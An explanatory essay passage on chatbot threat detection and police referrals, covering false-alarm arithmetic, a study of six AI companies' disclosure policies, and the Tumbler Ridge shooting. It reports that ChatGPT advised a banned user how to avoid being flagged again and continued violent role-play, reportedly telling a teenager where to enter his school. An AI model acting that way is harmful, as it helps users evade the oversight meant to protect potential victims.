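Lurye also describes a case closer to what chatbot companies do. A teenager joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, and the company alerted the FBI. The girl was arrested at school within hours.

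### How a court read a joke

In January 2010, snow closed the English airport from which Paul Chambers was due to fly. He tweeted that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I'm blowing the airport sky high!" (Inforrm, 2012). A court convicted him of sending a menacing message over a public network. His first appeal failed, but in July 2012 the High Court quashed the conviction.

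According to the summary in LCCSA's *[2012] EWHC 2157 (Admin)*, the judges held that a message is not menacing if it creates no fear or apprehension in those who receive it or might reasonably be expected to see it. LawTeacher's *Chambers v DPP* reports that they also found Chambers had intended a joke, "even if a poor joke in bad taste".

The tweet named a place and set a deadline, details that can make a threat look more serious. The context made it a joke, including the snow, the tone and the absurdity of announcing a bombing to one's followers. Two lower courts had the same context and still misread the tweet, so people can make this mistake as well as software.

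The High Court's test is hard to apply to a chatbot. Nobody expects Dana to see the gun message, so it may not frighten her, but she could still be in danger. The court was also deciding whether to punish someone, while flagging a message only sends it to a person for review. It can therefore be reasonable to flag a joke that no court should punish, as long as the reviewer can dismiss it.

### When role-play contains real details

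In the Texas case, OpenAI's staff faced the opposite problem. Mint, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a teenager asked ChatGPT to role-play scenes in which he shot his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of his school and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours at a time. OpenAI's employees debated whether to report him, and its leaders decided not to.

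As far as OpenAI's employees know, he has not committed any violence. That does not show that the decision was right, and an attack would not have shown that anyone could have predicted it. But the photos and the map were evidence about his real life, whatever he called the game. A system that ignored role-play would have discarded that evidence, and OpenAI's employees would not have debated the case.

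Excluding fiction makes sense in some settings. Moore and colleagues exclude it from their definition of delusional thinking, because otherwise they would count every character in a fantasy novel. In threat detection, a blanket exclusion would protect many innocent writers, but also anyone who presented a real plan as a story.

A user can start with fiction and come to believe it, without ever deciding to deceive anyone. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one person who had been discussing science fiction came to believe they were a character with supernatural powers. Another, who was writing screenplays, became strongly attached to a recurring character and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot that played it.

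A more sensible approach is to treat the fictional setting as one piece of evidence and look for facts about the user's own life, as a threat assessor would. Sample message 2 contains none, so the system should not flag it on its own. If the user then uploads a photo of their real manager's car, the system should flag the conversation even if the story continues.

This would still flag some fiction writers who research carefully or base a victim on their boss, and it would miss someone planning violence who kept all the real details out of the chat.

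## How many false alarms to expect

Even software that recognised every joke and every thriller would flag people who are sincerely furious but will never hurt anyone. The number of false alarms depends on how accurate the software is and how many of its users will attack somebody. When attackers are very rare, even accurate software can be wrong almost every time it flags someone.

### The arithmetic

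Sensitivity is the share of future attackers that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of harmless people that it leaves alone. A reviewer mostly wants to know something else, which is how likely a flagged user is to attack. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right. It also depends on the base rate, which here means the share of all the scanned users who will attack:

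PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The top line counts the attackers whom the detector flags, and the bottom line adds the harmless people it flags by mistake.

The figures in this example are all assumptions, because nobody has published real ones. Ten million users write something violent about a named person, and 100 of them will attack that person, so the base rate is 1 in 100,000. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

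Suppose a detector screens 10 million users, 100 of whom are attackers. It flags 90 of the attackers and 1% of the other 9,999,900 users, which is about 100,000 people. Only about one in 1,100 flags is correct. A flag is still informative, since a flagged user is about 90 times as likely to attack as the average user, but the average user's chance of attacking is only 1 in 100,000.

The table shows how the PPV changes with the number of attackers and the specificity, if sensitivity stays at 90%.

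| Attackers among ten million users | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |

Higher sensitivity would barely change these figures. A detector that flagged all 100 attackers and had a specificity of 99% would still have a PPV of just under 0.1%.

Some groups of users have a much higher base rate than users overall. Of the 613 convicted Australians whom Warren and colleagues traced, five killed the person they had threatened. If the same detector were equally accurate on a group like that, over 40% of its flags would be correct.

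### Why a second reader helps less than it seems

Suppose staff review every flagged conversation, are as accurate as the detector, and make their mistakes independently of it. They would confirm 81 of the 90 attackers and wrongly confirm about 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless users. The PPV would rise to 7.5%, meaning about one in 13 confirmed users would be an attacker.

Almost all of that improvement comes from assuming independence. On the same assumption, a third reader would leave 73 attackers and 10 harmless users flagged, so 88% of those flagged would be attackers. Three strangers reading the same chat are unlikely to predict killings that well.

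Their errors are likely to overlap because they all read the same words. The detector flagged these 100,000 harmless people because their messages looked dangerous, and many of the messages will look dangerous to a human too. A reviewer can easily dismiss a song lyric, but may have no way to rule out a user who meant what they wrote at night and had calmed down by morning.

Suppose reviewers would clear 99% of harmless users chosen at random, but only 80% of the harmless users whom the detector has flagged. About 20,000 false cases would then remain alongside the 81 true ones, for a PPV of 0.4%, or one in 250. Even if reviewers confirmed all 90 attackers the detector caught, perhaps because those were the obvious ones, the PPV would still be about 0.4%.

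New evidence, such as the brother saying he has never owned a gun, helps more than another reading of the same messages.

### When a false alarm is worth the harm

People tolerate some alarm systems even though nearly all their alarms are false. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, imagines an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in 1,000 is armed, 99% of the alarms are false. Most passengers don't mind, because a false alarm is only a small nuisance. If every alarm led to a full search, he notes, travellers would have to arrive hours early.

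The same reasoning gives a rule for responding to threats. Let *p* be the probability that a user will attack if nobody intervenes. Let *B* be the harm that a response can be expected to prevent if the user is a future attacker, and *C* the harm it does to a user who is not. The response is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

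*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Medical researchers use the same rule. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as performing an unnecessary invasive procedure. A patient should then have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The rule can also convert a risk threshold into a ratio of harms. A patient who would accept treatment at a 5% risk counts a missed disease as 19 times worse than unnecessary treatment, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

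For threats, the break-even probability depends heavily on the response. The next table uses invented numbers on a scale where an attack counts as 10,000 units of harm. *B* is 10,000 multiplied by the chance that the response prevents the attack.

| Response | Harm to a harmless user (*C*) | Chance of preventing an attack | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asks a question | 0.1 | 5% | 0.02% |
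| A counsellor visits | 4 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Armed police arrive | 100 | 50% | 2% |

On these numbers, the chatbot should question every flagged user, because 0.09% of them will attack. A counsellor should visit only those whom reviewers have also judged dangerous. Sending armed police makes sense if the reviewers' errors are independent of the detector's, because the PPV after review is then 7.5%, well above the 2% threshold, but not if the PPV is 0.4%. A company that wrongly assumed independence could therefore send armed police to some 20,000 harmless people.

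The result depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who counted an attack as 100,000 units would get a break-even probability of 0.2% for armed police, and so would send them even at a probability of 0.4%. The harm of a false alarm is just as open to dispute. Mint reports that OpenAI mentioned the distress an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family, but that distress is hard to quantify.

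*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an analysis that estimated break-even points for suicide prevention in American primary care. At an assumed specificity of 95%, a prediction model needed a PPV of 0.8% for suicide attempts before safety planning and a telephone call were cost-effective, and 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources. These thresholds are based on health benefits and financial costs, and do not include the harm of an unwanted police visit.

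A PPV is also an average over all flags, and the gun message should have a much higher *p* than the outburst. A company should therefore estimate the probability for the kind of conversation it is reviewing rather than apply one average to everybody.

Better estimates would not remove one moral difficulty. In the cancer example, the same patient bears both kinds of harm and can choose a threshold. Here Dana bears the harm of a missed attack, the user bears the harm of a false alarm, and neither of them sets the threshold. In *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, Meyerson argues that avoiding mistaken restrictions of liberty should have priority as a matter of political morality. On that view, adding up harms gives too little protection to innocent people. This is a strong argument against detaining someone on a 3% chance of violence, but a weak one against asking them a question.

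### How violence risk tools compare

Published tools for predicting violence appear to do far better than the detector in the example. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, reviewed nine common tools, four of them designed to predict violence. For those four, the median PPV was 41% among people rated as moderate or high risk.

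But in the typical sample, 32% of people were later violent. The tools had a combined sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of only 36%, so they wrongly flagged almost two-thirds of the people who did nothing violent. If a tool with the same accuracy were used on a group in which 1 in 100,000 people became violent, only about one flag in 70,000 would be right, which is hardly better than picking users at random. Fazel and colleagues also expect a smaller share of flags to be right where violence is less common, as in general psychiatry.

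Later work is not much more encouraging. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. Only nine gave such figures, with PPVs for violent reoffending between 30% and 74% and specificities between 55% and 85%. Even at 85% specificity, a detector would flag 1.5 million of the ten million users. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias.

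A chatbot company might still be able to reach a specificity of 99%. The risk tools have to distinguish between patients who mostly have a violent or criminal past, whereas many of the ten million users are obviously joking or exaggerating and should be easier to clear with software. Sincere threats are the difficult cases, and the company has much less information about them than a hospital would.

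Suicide prediction is a closer comparison in that suicide is rare. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that the algorithms had specificities above 90% but generally identified fewer than half of the cases. The assumed detector, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, is optimistic by comparison. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that up to 99.8% of patients rated as high risk do not die by suicide in the near future. Guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using these assessments to predict suicide.

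*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues that a model with a low PPV can still be useful, depending on the benefits and drawbacks of intervening. The guidelines can also be right, because a 0.2% risk may justify a telephone call but is a poor reason to lock someone up.

### Attacks that never happened

A supporter of referrals could object that, as in threat assessment, a successful referral looks the same as a false alarm. If police visit the user and nobody gets hurt, anyone who counts only attacks will count the referral as a false alarm, even if the visit saved Dana's life.

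The objection is correct, and the effect on the measured PPV can be large. Suppose the company refers the 1,081 users who remain after independent review, and police stop 60 of the 81 attackers among them. An auditor who counts attacks a year later finds 21 and calculates a PPV of 1.9%, when the true figure is 7.5%.

But prevented attacks cannot account for most of the apparent false alarms in this example. The auditor counts 1,060 false alarms, when there were really 1,000. If only 100 users would ever have attacked, referrals can have prevented at most 100 attacks.

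The weak point in that reply is its assumed figure of 100, because nobody can observe how many users would have attacked without intervention. Data from before a company began making referrals would help estimate that number. If the company claimed that referrals prevented 1,000 attacks a year, its users should have committed attacks at a correspondingly higher rate before referrals began. The comparison would still be rough, since police do not trace every attacker's chatbot account and other safeguards also change.

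Fazel and colleagues looked for the same problem in the studies they reviewed. In prospective studies, which assessed people and then followed them, clinicians would probably have tried to help those rated as high risk. If that help had prevented much of the violence, the tools should have seemed less accurate there than in retrospective studies, which worked from old records. The reviewers found no difference in accuracy. This is mildly reassuring about the published figures, but the evidence is indirect, and they called for clinical trials.

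A trial of police referrals would be very hard to run. Suppose 0.4% of eligible users would attack without a referral, and a referral would halve that. A standard calculation shows that the trial would need more than 20,000 users to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At OpenAI's recent rate of just over 200 referrals a quarter, enrolling that many would take about 25 years. Half of the users would also have to go unreferred, which nobody could defend for something like the gun message. A company could more reasonably compare two mild responses in borderline cases and measure whether users repeat the threat or give up a weapon.

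Police could also tell companies what they found. Finding a loaded gun and notes on Dana's route home would be strong evidence that the threat was real, while the absence of an attack is much weaker evidence that it was a false alarm. Without such follow-up, a count of referrals is of little use for judging their accuracy. Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that OpenAI gave no baseline for its count.

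## What companies say they will report

To apply the break-even rule, a company would have to decide how likely an attack must be before it calls the police. None of the large American AI companies publishes such a number. They use terms such as "imminent", "credible" and "good faith", scattered across safety notices, privacy policies and terms of service, and users have little else to tell them what might lead to a police visit.

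### OpenAI's two notices

OpenAI published its first rule on 26 August 2025, in the middle of a long post about users in distress. When the company detects users "planning to harm others", it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. If those reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". At the time it did not refer cases of self-harm. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that the passage made many readers furious.

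OpenAI published the second notice on 28 April 2026. Two months earlier, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it had told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria. OpenAI now described a review in stages. After the first human review, cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI writes, "we notify law enforcement".

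OpenAI has not published the structured criteria. The notice also sets no time limit for any stage, so the process might not finish before Dana leaves work at six.

The new wording replaces "may refer" with "we notify", which reads more like a commitment. It also adds the word "credible", which gives reviewers a clear reason to dismiss a joke. But the notice calls the referral criteria "flexible", because a user may not explicitly discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence even when the risk is real.

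### What this means for an angry user with no plan

The user names Dana in the outburst but gives no means or time. Under the August 2025 wording, a reviewer could reasonably have dismissed it because the user did not seem to be planning anything. Under the April 2026 wording, the missing details are no longer enough reason to dismiss it, and the reviewer has to consider whether the user has a plan that they have not typed.

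The notice still refers to "planned violence", so on a strict reading it does not cover a user with no plan. But a reviewer cannot tell whether a user has no plan or has not mentioned one, so the decision depends on earlier conversations and on how the user answered when the chatbot asked about hurting Dana. Someone who has complained about her every night for a month is therefore more likely to be reported than someone who had one outburst, even if neither would ever hurt her.

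Cheon and colleagues accept that the change makes missed attacks less likely, but they worry that it extends referral "into the realm of prediction", where a company reports people for what they might do. The risk must still be imminent and credible, which should keep the company from reporting most outbursts to the police. But whether a risk is imminent and credible is a reviewer's judgment, which a user would find much harder to dispute than a factual claim, such as that they own a gun.

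A rule that required a stated target, means and time would miss anyone who left out one of the three. A sensible compromise is to let strong evidence on one point make up for a gap on another. Buying a gun for an attack could make up for the lack of a date, though anger alone would not be enough to fill any gap. Cheon and colleagues propose something close to this.

### Eight criteria for a justified referral

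Their October 2026 study examines when a company can justify reporting a private conversation without being asked, and how much companies publish about this. It puts the burden of justification on the company, not the user.

To decide what would justify a referral, Cheon and colleagues compared three sets of American rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: the health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency provisions of the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. They drew up eight criteria and classed each as *required*, *presumptive* or *recommended*. A company cannot justify a referral that fails a required criterion. It can depart from a presumptive one only under a narrow exception it has published in advance. A recommended criterion gives the user extra protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

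| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Judgement | Does a person decide, using facts from the conversation, and has the company published which facts count? | Required |
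| Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Does the company say what it hands over, and send only what is necessary? | Required |
| Later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Does the company explain its procedure in advance, and tell the user after a referral? | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

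The strengths depend partly on how far the three sets of rules agree and partly on the researchers' own judgement. All three require imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues made it presumptive because a strict requirement would miss someone who has obtained a weapon for an attack but not chosen a day. Their exception applies when there is concrete evidence of means and preparations, and a human reviewer has confirmed that the person intends to attack and could realistically do so. None of the three sets of rules includes human review. The researchers added it because software makes mistakes and an arrest is hard to undo.

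### What the six companies publish

Cheon and colleagues then read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, collected between 9 and 12 October 2026. They left out later use, because only the state can control it, and counted the two kinds of notice separately. That gave eight judgements for each company, or 48 in all. Three evaluators made every judgement independently, and the majority decided when they disagreed.

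| Company (chatbot) | What it may report | Who decides, and on what basis | Who receives what | What users can learn in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff, from the conversation, its context and past behaviour | Police, for risks to others only; personal information, with no stated limit | The steps from detection to referral |
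| Anthropic (Claude) | Serious harm to any person or to property; anything else at its "sole discretion" | Good-faith belief | Police, government and others; inputs, outputs, actions and more | The situations only |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | The company's belief | Police; "limited information", which can include a user's content | The situations only |
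| Meta (Meta AI) | Emergencies such as risk of death; also fraud, rule-breaking, and threats to rights or property | Good-faith belief | Police, government, affiliates and others; "information" | The situations, and that detection can lead to the police |
| Google (Gemini) | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Good-faith belief | Someone "outside of Google"; personal information | The purpose only |
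| xAI (Grok) | Threats to rights or property, or to the safety of any person | Not stated | "Others"; what the user typed and Grok's replies | The purpose only |

OpenAI's documents are the most specific. OpenAI is the only company that limits police referrals to violence, requires that the violence be imminent, and says that a person makes the decision. Meta, Google and xAI say that staff may read conversations, but do not say whether this reading informs the decision to call the police. Only OpenAI says that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, and the other five companies do not rule out doing so.

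No company's policy requires an identifiable target. A therapist's duty under California's section 43.92 depends on a reasonably identifiable victim, but a user who wrote "I'm going to kill someone at work" could fall within any of these policies. This is mostly good for Dana but less so for the user, because a threat against nobody in particular is often a sign of a bad mood, and a reviewer has less to check it against.

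No company says which facts decide a referral either. A user cannot learn, for example, whether mentioning a relative's gun counts for more than repeating a threat. Companies have reason to withhold some detail, since someone planning violence who knew exactly which facts mattered could leave them out. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to keep the detection method private and publish only the kinds of fact that count, such as target, means, timing and preparation, which a determined attacker could guess anyway.

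No company promises to tell users when it reports them to the police on its own initiative. Every company except xAI says it normally notifies users when a government asks for their data, and Google and Meta add that if an emergency delays this notice, they will send it once the emergency has passed. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company may give users the reasons for an enforcement action and lets them appeal, but its list of such actions includes bans and warnings, not referrals to the police. A company has a reason not to tell the user straight away, because the news could push a dangerous person to act, but that reason usually no longer applies months later, when the police have closed the case.

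The companies' published statistics have the same gap. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. Although the periods differ, comparing this with the 200 or more referrals in the third quarter suggests that OpenAI now refers emergencies to the police far more often than the police make emergency requests to it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* notes that Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement and does not count Anthropic's own referrals.

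### When a company's own documents disagree

How well OpenAI compares depends on which of its documents one reads. Its US privacy policy, updated in September 2026, lets it share personal data with governments to protect its rights and property, to deal with breaches of its terms, and to protect the safety of its users or the public. The policy does not require the danger to be imminent or mention the April notice. Someone who read only the privacy policy would expect OpenAI to report far more than someone who read only the notice, which gives the impression that it reports little besides planned violence.

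No company says which of its documents prevails, so Cheon and colleagues let a passage specifically about referral override a general passage about sharing data. On that reading, OpenAI limits referral to imminent violence and Microsoft limits the information it hands over. If the general passages prevail, no company sets either limit.

This choice reversed the evaluators' conclusion about OpenAI. In the first round, they treated the broad passages as powers the companies had kept, and all three agreed that OpenAI had not narrowed its referrals to imminent risks. After settling on the other principle, they reread the seven affected judgements, and all three agreed, from the same OpenAI documents, that the company had narrowed them.

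The principle they settled on is a natural way to read a safety notice, but a court might not follow it. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff relied on the disclosure terms in Anthropic's privacy policy when he decided that the user could not expect confidentiality. A user who tried to hold OpenAI to its narrower safety notice might find that OpenAI's privacy policy already permitted the disclosure.

News reports also differ on Anthropic's rule for disclosing user data. In November 2026 Anthropic told the FBI about a South Korean man who had threatened in a chat to blow up its headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* attributes the disclosure to a rule about emergencies involving serious physical harm or death, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) cites a rule about serious harm to people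 *or property*. Both versions have a basis in Anthropic's documents. The narrower one comes from its policy on government requests, which Cheon and colleagues did not count because it seems to concern only how Anthropic answers the authorities.

They suggest adding one sentence to each privacy policy, saying that referrals of conversations follow the safety notice. This would be easy for a company whose notice describes what it really does. Companies may understandably prefer to keep the broad wording because they cannot foresee every danger and want protection from lawsuits. But Cheon and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Meta already describe in some detail how they alert a user's chosen contact or a teenager's parents. Companies that can explain this can probably also explain when they will contact the police.

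### How far to trust the study

All three evaluators co-authored the study, so they had helped write the criteria or at least put their names to them. They worked from the same guidelines and the same selection of key passages, although they also had the full texts. Their agreement therefore shows that they applied the guidelines consistently but cannot show that the guidelines are right, as they acknowledge.

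All three evaluators agreed on 40 of the 48 judgements (83%) in the first round and on 41 (85%) after the rereading. Most of that agreement came from easy questions, such as whether a company promises to notify users after a referral, which none does. On severity, minimal information and advance notice, all three agreed on only 11 of 18 judgements. The main findings are more reliable than those 18 judgements, because the evaluators were unanimous that no company requires an identifiable target, publishes the deciding facts or promises notice afterwards.

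Some entries in the table also rest on debatable readings. Microsoft's passage about emergencies comes from a company-wide page that may not cover Copilot, and without it Microsoft's policy would look much like Google's. Meta's terms mention contacting police "based on our assessment" just after describing its dedicated teams, which could mean that people decide whether to make contact. The study did not cover Grok within the social network X. The researchers found no law enforcement policy for xAI.

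More fundamentally, the study covers only what companies publish. Staff may follow strict internal rules that nobody outside the company has read, or ignore the published ones. Anthropic's wording is broader than OpenAI's, but this does not show that Anthropic reports more people.

### Changes since October 2026

On 30 October OpenAI announced the plan to let ChatGPT end chats that show someone fixating on violence. The standard for referral to the police seems unchanged. According to *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's post says the company reports imminent threats of violence to the police. The plan adds a milder response with a lower threshold. A user who keeps returning to the idea of hurting Dana could have the account paused without anyone deciding that an attack is near. Cheon and colleagues recommend this general approach, in which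 a company deals directly with the user in doubtful cases and refers only imminent threats to the police.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the announcement does not define the "warning signs" that will make ChatGPT more cautious. OpenAI says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably. It has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and data on how it investigates and responds. Users would learn more from even a few examples of cases it did and did not refer than from the word "credible".

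Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on 12 November. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* describes its new ban on sustained cruelty towards the chatbot, which makes an exception for ordinary frustration. Cheon and colleagues read the revised policy before it took effect and found no conditions for reporting users to outsiders. xAI updated its privacy policy on 11 October but did not change its disclosure terms. The table gives the wording of Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's policies as of 9 to 12 October.

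### Applying the criteria to the three messages

Cheon and colleagues discuss several borderline cases, two of which closely match the sample messages. In one, a person vents anger and writes "I want to kill them" without means, timing or preparation. They would not refer that person, and at most would suggest counselling. The sample outburst differs only in naming Dana. This meets the criterion of an identifiable target but adds nothing about means or timing, so the outburst should be handled the same way. The other case is fiction, which they also would not refer, so the short story stays private too.

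Their example of an immediate threat is someone who writes that they will attack a particular person tonight with a knife they already have. A company should refer this to the police once a reviewer has read the surrounding conversation and found the threat credible. The gun message is very similar, except that "at six" could mean today or any working day. If the reviewer cannot tell, the case could still fit the exception for concrete preparations, because the user has a gun and knows which door Dana uses. The police should then receive the threat and whatever they need to identify the user and Dana, but not the user's six months of complaints about work.

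The criteria require a company to publish the facts that decide a referral, and no company does. Taken literally, this means that no company could justify reporting the gun message today, although Cheon and colleagues plainly think that a company should report a threat of this kind. It would be better to treat publication as something a company owes all its users in advance, and to criticise the company for failing to do it, so that Dana does not lose protection because a privacy policy is vague.

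OpenAI's April notice leads to much the same results for the story and the gun message. The result for the outburst is harder to predict because it depends on what else the user has written and on who reads it. Anthropic's terms would permit a referral of the gun message, and do not rule out one for the outburst, if somebody at the company believed in good faith that Dana was in danger.

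## Reviewing a flagged conversation and deciding whether to refer it

A reviewer at the company who has never met the user usually has to form that belief. OpenAI asks its reviewers to judge both whether a flagged user has broken its rules and whether the user may commit violence. The answers can differ. A novelist who asks how to build a bomb breaks the rules but endangers no one. Someone who calmly asks what time Dana's office closes may be planning an attack, even though the question is within the rules.

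### Reading the conversation

OpenAI publishes an outline of its review but not the questions its staff work through. The methods of threat assessors suggest a sensible order.

The reviewer first reads what came before and after the flagged message. With the gun message, the most useful line may be the user's next one, answering the chatbot's question about going there today. The reviewer should also note who introduced each detail, because a door and a time that the user typed unprompted are stronger evidence than ones the chatbot suggested. A chatbot that goes along with a user's role-play can write much of an attack plan. Mint reports that in the Texas role-play, ChatGPT advised the teenager where to enter his school.

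The reviewer then looks for a target, the means, a time and any preparation, and separates what the user stated from what the reviewer inferred. In the gun message, the user states the first three, but it is unclear whether they have prepared anything. Because the user wrote "at six", the reviewer also has a deadline. If it is already five o'clock where the user lives, there may be no time for further checks before a referral.

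Otherwise, the reviewer checks earlier conversations, past flags and any other accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Searching for Dana's name, the gun and past threats is usually enough, and it lets the reviewer avoid reading the user's questions about their health or marriage.

If the case is still unclear, the reviewer asks a psychologist or a threat assessor. The expert has only the same text, but may notice that the user used to talk about complaining to the personnel department and now writes as if nothing is left to try.

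### Dismiss, warn, ban or refer

The reviewer should dismiss the flag on the short story, and the flag on the outburst if the user's answer was reassuring. Nobody outside the company then learns of the conversation. The company should keep a brief note of each dismissed flag for a limited time, so that the next reviewer can see if a new flag is the user's third in a month.

A warning suits someone who keeps typing threats but shows no sign of preparing to carry them out. It tells the user that staff may read such messages and gives them a chance to explain. But it could also make someone planning violence more careful, so it would be a poor response to the gun message.

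A ban stops the chatbot from helping with an attack or feeding a grievance. It is quick and doesn't involve the police, and at OpenAI the user can appeal it. However, the banned user still has the gun, and Dana hasn't been warned. The user can open another account or switch to another company's chatbot, and the reviewer can no longer see whether the threats are getting worse. If the reviewer thinks the user may really hurt someone, a ban alone mostly protects the company.

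Referral brings in people who can find Dana, look up the user's record and ask the brother about his gun. It can also send armed officers to the home of someone who was only venting. The gun message justifies that risk. But OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that warrants a ban, so the user may get the ban notice before the police arrive and guess that they are coming.

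### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over violent conversations without telling the police. Eight months later that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the ban in February 2026. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave more detail in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account, and staff then considered both a ban and a referral. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for telling the police.

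On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a teacher at the town's secondary school, injured about 25 other people and killed herself. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. It passed that account to the police.

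O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police forces, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon also asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The request was reasonable, because new criteria don't change old decisions unless somebody reviews them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. If staff had then reviewed earlier bans under the new criteria, they might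 have reported Van Rootselaar in time.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. He wrote that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" the community had suffered (Fortune, 2026).

### What rests on unnamed sources and lawsuits

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, first reported the disagreement inside OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, about a dozen employees discussed Van Rootselaar's messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Futurism's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* notes that a company spokesperson did not dispute this. The account is therefore better supported than most anonymous claims, although OpenAI has not published what those employees wrote.

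Less is certain about the conversations. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) draws on three unnamed sources and material from Van Rootselaar's chat history. According to the article, she used the second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban. She said she had named a famous real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed the scenario was not real. ChatGPT reportedly explained why such content would be flagged and advised her how to avoid it happening again. She went on discussing guns, explosives and mass killing for eight months. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. OpenAI did not respond to Mother Jones' questions.

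If this is accurate, the ban had little effect except to make her more careful. The case also shows why a reviewer needs to know about a user's earlier accounts. A question about when past school shootings happened could come from a student or a journalist, but it is alarming from someone the company has already banned for discussing a mass shooting.

Survivors and victims' families also allege in their lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision. He says the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no role.

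Outsiders can't yet check either version. In October 2026 OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In November it asked an American judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). There may be good privacy reasons for keeping some of this material closed, but without it outsiders can't judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence staff had in June 2025.

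### Would a rule about identifiable targets have caught it?

A rule that required an identifiable *person* would probably have missed this case. If Mother Jones is right, the first account named a mall, and shoppers there on an unknown day are no easier to identify than the neighbourhood children in *Thompson*, whom the California court considered too large a group to warn.

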